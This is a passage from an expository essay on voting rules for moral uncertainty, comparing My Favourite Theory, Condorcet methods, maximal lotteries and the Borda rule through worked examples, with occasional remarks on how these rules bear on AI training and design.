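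Gustafsson and Torpman also repaired two smaller faults in the simplest version of the rule, one of which concerns ties between theories. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may do whatever either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version prevents this by requiring him to follow, among equally credible theories, one that he has not violated more recently than the others. Because the sabotage violates the pro-choice view, he could not then act on that view by punishing himself.

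Simple My Favourite Theory also goes wrong when the favourite theory is indifferent between options. Suppose a theory with 60% credence permits both A and B, while a theory with 40% permits only A. Simple My Favourite Theory treats the options as equally appropriate, although only B carries moral risk. The repaired version breaks such ties using the second most credible theory, then the third, and so on. My Favourite Option needs no repair here because it already selects A, which is certain to be permissible, while B is only 60% likely to be.

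### Does their way of counting theories work?

Gustafsson and Torpman address the problem of dividing theories by treating two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Sophie is certain of this about her two forms of utilitarianism, they count as one theory with 60% credence, and the discovery makes no difference.

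Gustafsson and Torpman's principle gives much stranger results when someone is unsure about the details of a theory. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Tracy can distribute resources to produce a larger total benefit but leave people unequal, or to produce slightly less benefit but share it equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, which here favours the equal distribution. However, she doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Because these versions disagree in a few rare situations that she might face, the principle treats them as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory with 2%, and she must choose the unequal distribution although she is 98% confident that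 it is wrong.

The principle also makes Tracy's decision depend on choices she may never face. If she became certain that the rare situations would not arise, the 98 versions would merge into one theory and the recommendation would reverse, even though neither her moral views nor her present options had changed. The designers of an AI system that serves many people could rarely be certain that two distinct theories will agree in every case the system handles, so they would have to divide theories very finely.

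Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because of a different problem with sequences of choices, but he still thinks that Tracy's case fails as an objection to it. He argues that the objection must rely on one of two assumptions. The first is that one should do what is most likely to be right, but this is My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use that grouping instead.

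One could reply that the objection needs only the weaker assumption that a theory with tiny credence should not override nearly all the others. Gustafsson anticipates this and answers that such a principle still permits value pumps, though more rarely. No theory can favour every swap in a series that leaves the agent worse off by that theory's own ranking. In a series of three swaps, each theory can therefore favour at most two, so the average support for a swap is at most two thirds. For every swap to have at least 98% support, the series must contain at least 50 swaps. Someone might reasonably accept that risk to avoid acting on a theory with 2% credence.

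The other half of Gustafsson's dilemma is more promising, but nobody has yet supplied a grouping that clearly works. Building on a suggestion by Tarsney, Gustafsson proposes grouping theories whose magnitudes can be compared with one another. The agent finds the group with the highest total credence and maximises expected choiceworthiness within it. This would help Tracy if the versions of prioritarianism were comparable with one another. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if none of her theories are comparable, each forms its own group and utilitarianism still wins with 2% credence.

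Gustafsson also considers the complaint that his principle is biased against theories with an adjustable element, because no exact version of such a theory is likely to get much credence. Prioritarianism is one example, since the extra weight it gives to the worse off can vary. He replies that the bias may be justified, because arbitrariness is a drawback in a moral theory. But Tracy should already have accounted for this drawback when setting her credence in prioritarianism as a whole. If she still gives it 98%, penalising the theory for arbitrariness again in the decision rule counts the drawback twice.

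### When is simplicity worth it?

My Favourite Option sometimes loses little or nothing by ignoring the lower places. With only two options, the first place determines the whole ranking. With more options, one that has more than half of the first places is also the Condorcet winner, whatever the rest of the rankings look like. To be guaranteed a win under the Borda rule as well, an option needs a share of first places greater than (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of options. This is more than two thirds with three options and more than 90% with ten.

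Majority voting also loses nothing when every theory only sorts options into permissible and impermissible. My Favourite Option ranks each option by the total credence in the theories that permit it. Pairwise comparison produces the same ranking, because a theory that treats two options alike does not affect how those two compare. The version of the Borda rule that MacAskill and colleagues use also produces this ranking, because its treatment of ties puts every option a theory permits n points above every option it forbids, where n is the number of options.

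In other cases, the decision-maker has to weigh the loss against the effort of obtaining complete rankings. It may not be worth working out how every theory ranks twenty options if the decision is minor and one option is far ahead. Developers face the same trade-off when they keep only the majority label for each item in a training dataset.

My Favourite Theory is harder to justify by its simplicity. As Sophie's case shows, even a theory with more than half of the credence may lose its lead if someone divides it into separate versions. The less credible theories can also remain a permanent minority. The main advantage of My Favourite Theory is that the agent follows one theory from choice to choice. This matters most if she faces many connected choices and one theory would remain her favourite under any reasonable way of counting theories.

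Neither majority rule suits Julia's situation well. The three options have almost equal shares of first places, and she already knows the complete rankings. With very little extra work, she could compare the leading verdict, conviction, with each of its two rivals and see that it loses to both.

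## Can pairwise comparison cope with cycles and changes of belief?

Pairwise comparison works well for Julia because the retrial beats both of its rivals. But MacAskill and colleagues describe another decision in which every option loses to some other option. Jason, a manager, has one job to offer and three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. C is a young black man from a poor background who could find work elsewhere. Jason is unsure which of these facts matter morally.

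| View | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory: hiring A would be compassionate | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism: only qualifications count | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism: only the benefit to society counts | 40% | C, A, B |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The results form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever applicant Jason hires, theories with at least 60% of his credence rank one of the others higher.

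### Breaking a cycle

The Simpson–Kramer method, a simple Condorcet extension, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A and B each lose a contest by 40 points, while C's only defeat is by 20, so Jason should hire C. MacAskill and colleagues think this is the right answer for a reason independent of the method. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so each applicant comes first once, second once and last once. Only the credences break the symmetry, so the ranking with the most credence should prevail. The Borda rule also selects C, with 110 points to A's 100 and B's 90.

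With three options, the choice among the better-known Condorcet extensions hardly matters. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), Condorcet's 1785 proposal is unambiguous for three candidates and agrees with many modern methods. In a cycle, it amounts to ignoring the narrowest victory. For Jason, that is B's victory over C, which leaves C above A above B. With more options, the methods can give different results. They also differ in whether they resist clones, which are options identical or nearly identical to another in the set.

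| Method | Procedure | Result for Jason | Resists clones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Count the contests that each option wins | Three-way tie | No |
| Simpson–Kramer | Find the option with the smallest worst defeat | C | No |
| Schulze | Compare chains of victories between options, where a chain is only as strong as its weakest link | C | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Accept victories from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | C | Yes |

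The Schulze method ranks C above B because C beats A and A beats B, each by 70 to 30. That chain is stronger than B's direct win over C, which has only 60% support. Under ranked pairs, Jason accepts the two 70–30 results and skips B's win over C because it would complete the cycle.

The Copeland rule ignores margins, so it cannot separate the applicants. It also goes wrong when a fourth applicant is added who matches B in every respect that matters to the three theories. A now beats both B and the copy, so A gets the job with two wins while everyone else has one. This matters for AI because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, developers in effect apply the Copeland rule when they reduce each comparison to its majority label before training.

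Clones can change which option the Simpson–Kramer method selects if they form a cycle among themselves. In the earlier example, an assistant can answer a risky question with a warning or decline, and theories with 60% of the credence favour answering. If the warning can go at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the credence is evenly divided between three rotated rankings of these versions, each version loses to another by about 67 to 33. Declining loses to every version, but only by 60 to 40, so it has the smallest worst defeat and the Simpson–Kramer method selects it. The Schulze method and ranked pairs select a version of the answer. They are harder to explain than the Simpson–Kramer method, but much safer when the options are a language model's possible answers.

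### How common are cycles?

The choice between these methods would matter little in practice if cycles were rare. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a 2025 result by Liu and co-authors shows that the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. A simple model suggests that the number of answers matters at least as much.

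Suppose people rank answers independently of one another, and every ranking is equally likely. With three answers, the chance of a cycle approaches about 9% as the number of people grows. With 300 answers, we can form 100 separate groups of three, each with an independent 9% chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none of them does is roughly one in ten thousand.

Real rankings, however, are correlated, because people agree that some answers are terrible and moral theories often share commitments. Enough structure can rule out cycles altogether, as the single-peaked rankings did in the pet example. A cycle may also be harmless. If one answer beats each of the other 299, it wins even if some of those 299 form a cycle.

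Whether a cycle shows up also depends on how finely one distinguishes the answers. Dong and colleagues study reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give each answer a score. In their example, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the first answer would have to score both higher and lower than the third. If the model registers only one of the answers' two features, it cannot distinguish the first answer from the third and must give them the same score. This removes the cycle, but it also loses the information that people prefer the third answer to the first.

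Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. Finer representations of the items lost less information but made the preferences harder to fit with a single score. That is evidence of inconsistency in real data, but not necessarily of cycles, because a single score can fit poorly even when the majorities are transitive. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 60 to 40, then scores that fit the first two results in the standard model predict that A beats C by about 69 to 31.

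A designer with a handful of theories and options can easily check for a Condorcet winner, since three options require only three pairwise comparisons and ten require 45. The designer therefore does not need a general estimate of how often cycles occur. Such an estimate matters more when a system must handle many decisions that nobody will check individually.

### When more confidence backfires

MacAskill and colleagues accept that Condorcet extensions are the "gold standard" in voting theory but reject them for moral uncertainty because they respond badly to changes in credence.

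They make the point with Jane, a military commander who must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She has 100 soldiers and faces 100 enemy soldiers. Her options are:

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills 10 enemy civilians but no soldiers
- B: bomb an ammunition factory, which kills 10 enemy engineers, with 90 soldiers surviving on each side
- C: go in moderately armed without attacking first, with 75 soldiers surviving on each side
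- D: go in heavily armed, with 95 of her soldiers and none of the enemy's surviving

She has credence in five theories. The last column gives her credences after new arguments for the fifth theory raise her credence in it from 1/16 to 5/20. Her credences in the other four stay in the same proportions to one another.

| Theory | Ranking | Before (sixteenths) | After (twentieths) |
|---|---|---|---|
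| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism: enemy soldiers' deaths do not count | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism: as above, but killing as a means is mildly worse | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism: no killing of civilians as a means | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism: no killing of civilians or engineers as a means | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

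These credences give the following results.

| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–5 | 11–9 |
| A against C | 11–5 | 11–9 |
| A against D | 5–11 | 5–15 |
| B against C | 12–4 | 12–8 |
| B against D | 9–7 | 9–11 |
| C against D | 10–6 | 14–6 |

Before the update, the worst defeats of A, B, C and D are by margins of 6/16, 6/16, 8/16 and 4/16. The Simpson–Kramer method selects D because its worst defeat is the smallest of these. After the update, the margins are 10/20, 2/20, 4/20 and 8/20, so the method selects B. It switches from D to B even though the fifth theory, the only one to gain credence, ranks D above B, and even though D now beats B in their direct contest, which B won before the update.

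This happens because the fifth theory ranks C above D and B above A, so the extra credence doubles the margin by which D loses to C and cuts the margin by which B loses to A from 6 to 2. Together, these changes replace the theory's second choice, D, with its third, B. The Schulze method and ranked pairs also switch from D to B.

MacAskill and colleagues call the condition that fails here Updating Consistency. It requires that if A is more appropriate than B, A remains so when the decision-maker raises her credence in a theory that ranks A above B and lowers her other credences proportionally. They argue that when theories supply only rankings, appropriateness should depend only on how high each theory ranks an option and how much credence the decision-maker has in that theory. It would then be perverse for more credence in a theory that favours A over B to count against A.

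The Borda rule meets the condition because its scores are sums. A theory that ranks A above B always adds to A's lead, and it adds more as its credence grows. In Jane's case, the scores of A, B, C and D are 27, 26, 19 and 24 before the update, and 27, 30, 31 and 32 after it. The winner changes from A, the fifth theory's last choice, to D, its second. (The book multiplies the fifth theory's scores by 4 instead of 5 after the update, which puts B above C, but D wins either way.)

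### Moulin's theorem

A better way of breaking cycles would not solve the problem. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options, every Condorcet extension that always selects a single winner violates the corresponding condition for elections, so a voter can sometimes get a better result by staying at home. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox. Moulin's original proof requires at least 25 voters, but the result still applies here because small shares of credence can serve as voters.

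Jane's case contains most of the proof. Suppose a Condorcet extension that meets the updating condition selects X, even though some option Y beats X by more than Y's own worst defeat. Now add credence to a theory that ranks X first, Y second and everything else lower. The updating condition requires X to remain the winner, because any other result would be worse by that theory's ranking. But if the added credence is larger than Y's worst defeat and smaller than Y's lead over X, Y now beats every other option, and a Condorcet extension must select it. This contradiction shows that such a rule cannot select X.

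With only Jane's first four theories, weighted 5, 3, 3 and 4, A beats B and C by 7 and A's worst defeat is by 5, so neither B nor C can win. D beats A by 5 and D's worst defeat is by 3, so A cannot win either, which leaves D. When the fifth theory is added with a weight of 5, B beats C by 4 and B's worst defeat is by 2, which excludes C. C beats D by 8 and C's worst defeat is by 4, which excludes D. D beats A by 10 and D's worst defeat is by 8, which excludes A. Only B remains, although the added theory ranks D above B. No Condorcet extension can avoid this, whatever its procedure for breaking cycles. The result also holds for more than four options, because we can put the others at the bottom of every ranking.

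With three options, however, the Simpson–Kramer method avoids this problem. When a theory gains credence, its last choice does worse in both pairwise contests by the full amount of the gain, and no other option's worst defeat can grow by more than that. The last choice therefore cannot overtake either of the other options. By the same reasoning, neither of the other options can overtake the theory's first choice.

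Even with many options, giving a theory more credence can change the winner to an option that theory ranks lower only if there is no Condorcet winner either before or after the update. If there is one at both times and it changes, the new winner must have lost to the old one before the update and beaten it afterwards. Extra credence in a theory can reverse that result only if the theory ranks the new winner above the old one. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on how common cycles are, which MacAskill and colleagues do not discuss.

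MacAskill and colleagues base their argument for Updating Consistency on evidence, not fairness. If Jane comes to think a theory more plausible, she has more reason to believe what it implies, including that D is better than B, so it would be odd for her to abandon D for B on those grounds. This argument applies to theories even though the no-show paradox is unfair only to voters, who have interests and may regret having voted. MacAskill and colleagues rely on a similar difference between theories and voters when they dismiss the advantage that Condorcet extensions offer against strategic voting, since theories cannot vote strategically.

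Condorcet extensions have a related problem when groups of theories or people merge. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* reports a theorem by Young and Levenglick (1978) that no Condorcet extension satisfies reinforcement, the requirement that if two separate electorates choose the same winner, the combined electorate does too. Suppose Jason's company asks two ethics panels of equal size about the applicants. The first panel divides as Jason's credences do, so the Simpson–Kramer method selects C. In the second panel, 55% rank C above B above A, and 45% rank B above C above A, so C wins again. In the combined panel, B beats C by 52.5 to 47.5 and A by 65 to 35, so the method selects B, the Condorcet winner. A developer could run into this by pooling judgements from several countries instead of counting each country separately.

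These considerations lead MacAskill and colleagues back to scoring rules, which they describe as the only common and plausible voting systems that satisfy Updating Consistency. (My Favourite Theory also satisfies it, since raising credence in a theory can only make that theory the favourite or leave the favourite unchanged.) They single out the Borda rule by adding a condition called Cancellation, which requires all options to be equally appropriate if, for every pair, credence is evenly split over which is better.

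Cancellation is easier to doubt than Updating Consistency. If half the credence is in the ranking A above B above C and half is in the reverse, B might seem the safer choice because neither ranking puts it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B for this reason is a form of risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral when maximising expected choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral here too. This shows that the two positions are consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who wants to be cautious in both settings.

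### Leaving the choice open

Moulin's theorem concerns rules that select a single winner. Tarsney, who also objects to how the Borda rule treats ordinal theories and lists of options, recommends a pairwise rule that can leave several options standing. It uses a stricter relation than winning a contest. A covers B if all of the following hold:

- A beats B
- A beats every option that B beats
- every option that beats A also beats B

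The McKelvey uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so if one exists, it is the set's only member.

In Jason's case, the set contains all three applicants. A beats B, for example, but does not cover B, because B beats C and A does not. The same reasoning applies to the other two contests.

In Jane's case, the uncovered set is A, B and D before the update, because B covers C. After the update, it is A, C and D, because A now covers B. D is therefore acceptable throughout. C, the fifth theory's first choice, has replaced B, its third, so the result has improved by that theory's ranking. This case therefore counts against the Simpson–Kramer method but not against Tarsney's proposal.

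Tarsney claims only that his rule mostly avoids the force of the objection. Suppose Jason's credences in virtue theory, non-consequentialism and consequentialism are 55%, 30% and 15%. A beats both rivals and is the only uncovered option. He then raises his credence in consequentialism to 32%, which reduces the others to 44% and 24%. C now beats A by 56 to 44, the cycle returns and all three applicants are uncovered. Greater confidence in consequentialism has made B acceptable, although consequentialism ranks B last. This violates Updating Consistency, since A was more appropriate than B before the update and is now only equally appropriate. But the violation is much milder than what happens to Jane under the Simpson–Kramer method, because A remains acceptable and so does C, which consequentialism ranks first.

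The drawback is that the rule can leave the choice undecided. Jason began with three applicants and still has three, including the one with the lowest Borda score. The rule also ignores the size of each victory, so he would get the same answer if every contest in the cycle were 51 to 49. If he adds a fixed procedure for choosing one option from the set, the combined rule is a Condorcet extension with a single winner, and with four or more options Moulin's theorem applies again. An AI system that advises people could list the uncovered options and let the user decide, but one that has to act by itself needs a way to choose among them.

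### Drawing lots

A system can also choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise comparison. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. For Jason, the lottery gives A a 20% chance and B and C 40% each.

We can check this by comparing the lottery with each applicant. Against A, the lottery has a 40% chance of drawing B, who loses to A by 40 points, and a 40% chance of drawing C, who beats A by 40, so its average margin is zero. Against B, it gains 8 on average when it draws A (20% of 40) and loses 8 when it draws C (40% of 20). Against C, it loses 8 through A and gains 8 through B. No applicant beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of applicants can beat it either.

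B's 40% chance may seem surprising, since the Borda rule puts B last. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's chance is high because C beats A by a wide margin and B beats C. Someone who thinks C is clearly the best choice for Jason will count this against maximal lotteries.

In return, maximal lotteries avoid several of the problems above. A copy of B would share B's 40% and leave the chances of A and C unchanged. If two panels have the same maximal lottery, it is also maximal for the combined panel, because the panels' margins add up.

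Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Updating Consistency. If we draw one option from the lottery before an update and another, independently, from the lottery after it, the theory that gained credence is at least as likely to rank the new draw above the old one as the reverse. This is because the new lottery cannot beat the old one under the old credences, and the old lottery cannot beat the new one under the new credences. Any difference between these two comparisons comes from the added credence, so the theory that gained it cannot favor the old lottery over the new one.

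Before Jane's update, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/7, B 3/7 and D 3/7. After it, B has 4/7, C has 1/7 and D has 2/7. By the fifth theory's ranking, it is worse that D has become less likely and B more likely, but better that A, its last choice, is no longer possible and that C, its first choice, now is. Overall, a draw from the new lottery has a 39% chance of being better by that ranking than a draw from the old one, and a 24% chance of being worse.

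*Doing the best one can* argues that settling a moral question by chance is sometimes the only rational option. When a morally motivated agent cannot assign exact values to some of the available acts without being arbitrary, she cannot be certain which act is best. This supports using some kind of lottery in such cases, though not necessarily with the probabilities of a maximal lottery.

Jason's decision is fairly well suited to a lottery, because three people want a job that he cannot divide and a draw gives each of them a chance. A lottery is much less comfortable for Jane's decision. Before the update, hers includes a one in seven chance of bombing a hospital, and it would be hard to justify this to the victims by saying that a random draw selected it. Theories with 5/16 of her credence rank that option last, but the lottery cannot reflect that it may be an atrocity, because rankings do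 not contain that information.

Language models already choose their words at random in most uses, and some training methods aim for a maximal lottery over answers. But an AI system may answer the same question many times. If it followed Jason's lottery, it would recommend different applicants to managers who asked identical questions, and a manager who disliked the result could ask again. The developer could prevent this by drawing once and using the result in every similar case, but then the views that lost the draw would have no influence on later decisions.

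## Why does the Borda rule depend on the list of options?

The Borda rule gives every option a score, so it needs neither a lottery nor a special procedure for breaking cycles. It also uses every place in every ranking and satisfies Updating Consistency. A rule that gives 10 points for first place, 9 for second and 0 for third has all these properties too. The reason to prefer the Borda rule's equal steps between places is Cancellation, which requires a tie when every pair of options is evenly balanced.

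### Where the equal steps come from

H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition. To see why with three options, let first place be worth 1 point, the middle place s and last place 0. If half the credence is in the ranking A, B, C and half is in C, B, A, then A and C each score ½ and B scores s. Every pair is evenly balanced, so the condition requires all three options to tie, and s must be ½, as in the Borda rule.

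With four options, where first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, a ranking and its reverse show only that the two middle places together are worth 1 point. Another balanced set, in which the rankings ABCD, DCAB, CBAD and DBAC each have a quarter of the credence, determines how that point is split between them. A is first once and third three times, while B is second three times and last once. For A and B to tie, second place must be worth ⅔ and third place ⅓.

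Someone who rejects Cancellation out of caution wants s, the value of the middle place, to be more than ½, so that B wins in the three-option case. MacAskill and colleagues answer this by analogy with expected choiceworthiness, but they could add that raising s above ½ can make an option win even though it loses to every other option head to head. Suppose s is 0.6 and the credences are 49% in A, B, C, 2% in A, C, B and 49% in C, B, A. B then wins with 58.8 points to A's 51 and C's 50.2, although it loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, proves that every scoring rule except the Borda rule makes this kind of error for some set of rankings, selecting an option even though a rival beats it head to head and also does better against every third option.

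Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), which lists moral uncertainty among its applications, contains a more basic reply to the cautious. If we have only rankings, we have no basis for defining risk aversion. The gap between first and last place in a merely ordinal theory has no size, so avoiding last place does not protect anyone from a loss of any particular size. I find this more convincing than the appeal to expected choiceworthiness, but it also raises the question of why the Borda rule should count a gap of two places twice as much as a gap of one.

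### A bad option that changes the winner

Suppose someone has £10 and can either repay a friend (A) or give the money to a famine charity (B). She has 60% credence in theories on which repaying the friend is better and 40% in theories on which giving to the charity is better, so A wins. She then notices that she could also give £9 to the charity and burn the remaining pound (C). Every theory ranks C below B.

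| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |

A now scores 120, B 140 and C 40. Under the Borda rule, she should give the £10 to charity because the list includes the option of burning some of it.

The Borda rule depends on the list of options because it counts a theory's support for one option over another once, plus once more for each option the theory ranks between them. The theories that favour A place it directly above B, so their 60% counts once. The others place C between B and A, so their 40% counts as 80%, which outweighs the 60%.

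Adding more wasteful gifts would make the effect larger. If theories with credence w favour B and rank k worse versions of it above A, B wins when w × (k + 1) exceeds 1 − w. With 99 such versions, B wins even if the theories that favour it have only 1% credence. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Nehring shows that any undominated option can become the Borda winner if we add enough suitably chosen dominated ones.

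Nehring asks whether the extra options could justify changing one's mind. If we know what they are, as with the burned pound, we learn nothing new about A and B from them. If we see only labels, some theories' ranking many options between B and A might be a slight reason to favour B, much as in Maskin's argument for his modified independence condition. But such a slight reason seems unlikely to outweigh 99% of the credence.

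### Changing the rankings and changing the list

Suppose that all three options in the example stay on the list, but the 40% theories move C to the bottom, so that their ranking becomes B, A, C. A now beats B by 160 to 140, although no theory has changed its ranking of A and B. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which concerns changes in the rankings of a fixed list.

Under the original rankings, removing C from the list changes the winner from B to A. This violates Contraction Consistency, which requires the most appropriate options to stay the same when we remove only options that were not among them.

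A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a rule could follow the most credible theory when there are two options and the second most credible when there are more. It meets Arrow's condition on any given list, because only one theory's ranking matters, but adding a third option can reverse its ranking of the first two. Conversely, we could calculate Borda scores from a fixed list of options, whether or not they are all available. Removing an available option would then leave every other option's score unchanged, but the comparison between any two options would still depend on where theories rank the others.

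MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the failure of Contraction Consistency with Jason's three applicants. C has the highest Borda score, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40. This case is less damaging than it looks, because in a cycle every rule that selects a single winner and follows the majority between two options has the same problem. Whichever applicant wins, a majority prefers one of the others, so the winner loses if the third withdraws. The £10 example, by contrast, has no cycle. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so a Condorcet extension selects A whether or not C is on the list.

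MacAskill and colleagues are not sure how serious the Borda rule's violation of Contraction Consistency is, but they think one could reasonably find this a compelling objection. They discuss two reasons for wanting the condition to hold. The first is that violating it encourages tactical voting, which they again dismiss because theories cannot vote tactically. The second is that violating it could expose an agent to a money pump. They call money pump arguments dubious and cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences across choice situations are not vulnerable to money pumps.

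The reply about money pumps creates a problem for MacAskill and Ord's argument against My Favourite Option. They used a money pump in which three trades took Ursula from A to the worse option A′. All the voting rules agree when there are two options, so the Borda rule recommends the same three trades if she considers them one at a time. Either money pumps count against both rules or Ursula's case does not count against My Favourite Option.

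### How many ways are there to flick a switch?

The number of options, which we have so far taken as known, depends on how finely we divide them. Someone can give £10 as a note or in coins, today or tomorrow, with or without a message, and each combination could count as a separate option. In *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), the thesis behind much of the book, MacAskill defines an option as a set of possible worlds that the decision-maker can bring about. An option can include her intention and motive as well as the action and its outcome, so we can divide almost any option further.

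MacAskill and colleagues show why this matters with an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is about to kill five people. A bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Flick, push, do nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick and push equally |
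| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, flick, push |

Flicking the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90 under the version of the rule that subtracts the number of better options from the number of worse ones. Now suppose the switch works whether she flicks it left or right, and every theory ranks the two equally. If we count these as two options, each still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins.

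Adding an exact duplicate of flicking gives doing nothing another favourable comparison, because theories with 60% of the credence rank doing nothing above flicking. The two versions of flicking tie with each other, so neither gains from that comparison. It seems absurd that the bystander should let five people die because the switch moves in two directions.

### Giving options a size

MacAskill and colleagues reply that they should have included a measure in the definition of the Borda rule from the start. A measure states how much of the space of possibilities each option occupies. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of that space than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with his left hand. The repaired rule works as follows:

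1. Give each option a size, so that the sizes add up to 1.
2. For each theory, add up the sizes of the options ranked below the one being scored and subtract the sizes of those ranked above it.
3. Multiply each result by the credence in the theory and add up the products.
4. If an option turns out to have several versions, divide its size between them.

The sizes have the mathematical form of probabilities, but they do not represent how likely the bystander is to choose each option. If each of her three options has size ⅓, flicking scores 16⅔, doing nothing 13⅓ and pushing −30. Splitting flicking into two versions leaves all the scores unchanged, whether each version has size ⅙ or the split is uneven. The measure also allows for infinitely many options. If the options below A have sizes ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, the sizes add up to ½, whereas counting the options would give no usable score.

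This solves the problem of exact duplicates but not the problem of the burned pound. Suppose repaying the friend has size ½, and the full gift and the wasteful gift to charity share the other half. If each gift gets ¼, the full gift beats repaying the friend by 15 to 10. Repaying the friend wins only if the wasteful gift has a size below ⅕.

More generally, if the list contains only A, a minority's favourite and worse versions of that favourite, and the minority ranks all of those versions above A, its favourite wins when the versions have a combined size above 1 − 2w, where w is the minority's credence. A view with 1% credence would need them to fill more than 98% of the space. The measure limits the damage, since listing more versions within the same region of possibilities has no further effect, but whether there is any damage depends on the sizes.

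### Where do the sizes come from?

In the train example, with the credences above, flicking wins if the size of pushing is above 2/7, and doing nothing wins if it is below. If three options have equal sizes, pushing has size ⅓ and flicking wins, but with four equal options its size falls to ¼ and doing nothing wins. The measure guarantees that the answer stays the same once we have assigned the sizes, but we still need another way to choose them.

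Pushing is also a dominated option, since no theory ranks it above flicking and two rank it below. If pushing were not on the list, doing nothing would beat flicking by 60 to 40. The measure protects the result that the bystander should flick the switch, but that result already depended on including an option she has no reason to choose.

Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would solve this problem. He argues that the result would probably still be implausibly sensitive to irrelevant empirical features. For instance, if an option's size reflected the number of bodily movements that could carry it out, a wider bridge could offer more ways of pushing the man and so change whether the bystander should flick the switch. We could instead give each morally distinct option the same size, but theories disagree about which options are morally distinct. Simple Kantianism treats flicking and pushing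 alike, while sophisticated Kantianism does not.

A designer must also decide which options the measure should cover. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish a Narrow version of the rule, which covers only the options available in a given decision, from a Broad version, which covers all conceivable options. The Broad version satisfies Contraction Consistency because an option keeps its score whatever else is available. It would also protect Ursula. If her four options are the only conceivable ones, A scores 200, B 168, C 132 and A′ 100, so she keeps A and refuses every trade.

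The authors prefer the Narrow version, though not confidently. Their main practical reason is that nobody knows even roughly where a given act ranks among all conceivable acts. A designer could compromise by fixing a moderately sized list of reference options in advance and scoring everything against it. This would make decisions consistent, which is valuable in a system that makes many of them. But the choice of reference options would influence every decision, and Tarsney's question about what justifies that choice would remain unanswered.

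### Ranks treated as amounts

Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule seems to treat merely ordinal theories as if they contained magnitudes. With Kant's ethics, for example, it gives failing to help 2 points, lying 1 and murder 0, as if the gaps between them were equal. Adding an act that ranks between lying and murder doubles the gap between their scores.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the Borda rule is a way to reach a principled decision when theories are incomparable, not an account of how the theories actually compare. The scores need not describe anything in Kant's ethics, just as an election result need not measure how much voters care. This is a fair reply to the charge of misrepresenting Kant, but it does not explain why adding an act ranked between lying and murder should give the Kantian view more influence over the choice between those two.

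One could defend equal steps as the neutral assumption for someone who knows nothing about the gaps between options. Nehring compares this to assigning equal probabilities when one knows nothing about the possibilities, and says that such ignorance arguably rules out calculating expected utility in both cases. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour might give red a probability of ½ if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but ⅓ if they are "red", "blue" and "green". Equal steps likewise depend on how someone has drawn up the list of options.

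### Options that a theory does not compare

The Borda rule also requires every theory to rank every option, with ties allowed. MacAskill and colleagues set aside theories on which some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Elkin argued in 2024 that an extended Borda rule designed for such theories fails.

Suppose an agency can fund a hospital, the same hospital with one extra bed, or a school. On some theory, the larger hospital is better than the smaller one, but neither hospital is comparable with the school. If we score each option by subtracting the number of better options from the number of worse ones, the larger hospital scores 1, the school 0 and the smaller hospital −1. Even someone certain of this theory would then have to treat the larger hospital as more appropriate than the school, and the school as more appropriate than the smaller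 hospital, although the theory supports neither comparison.

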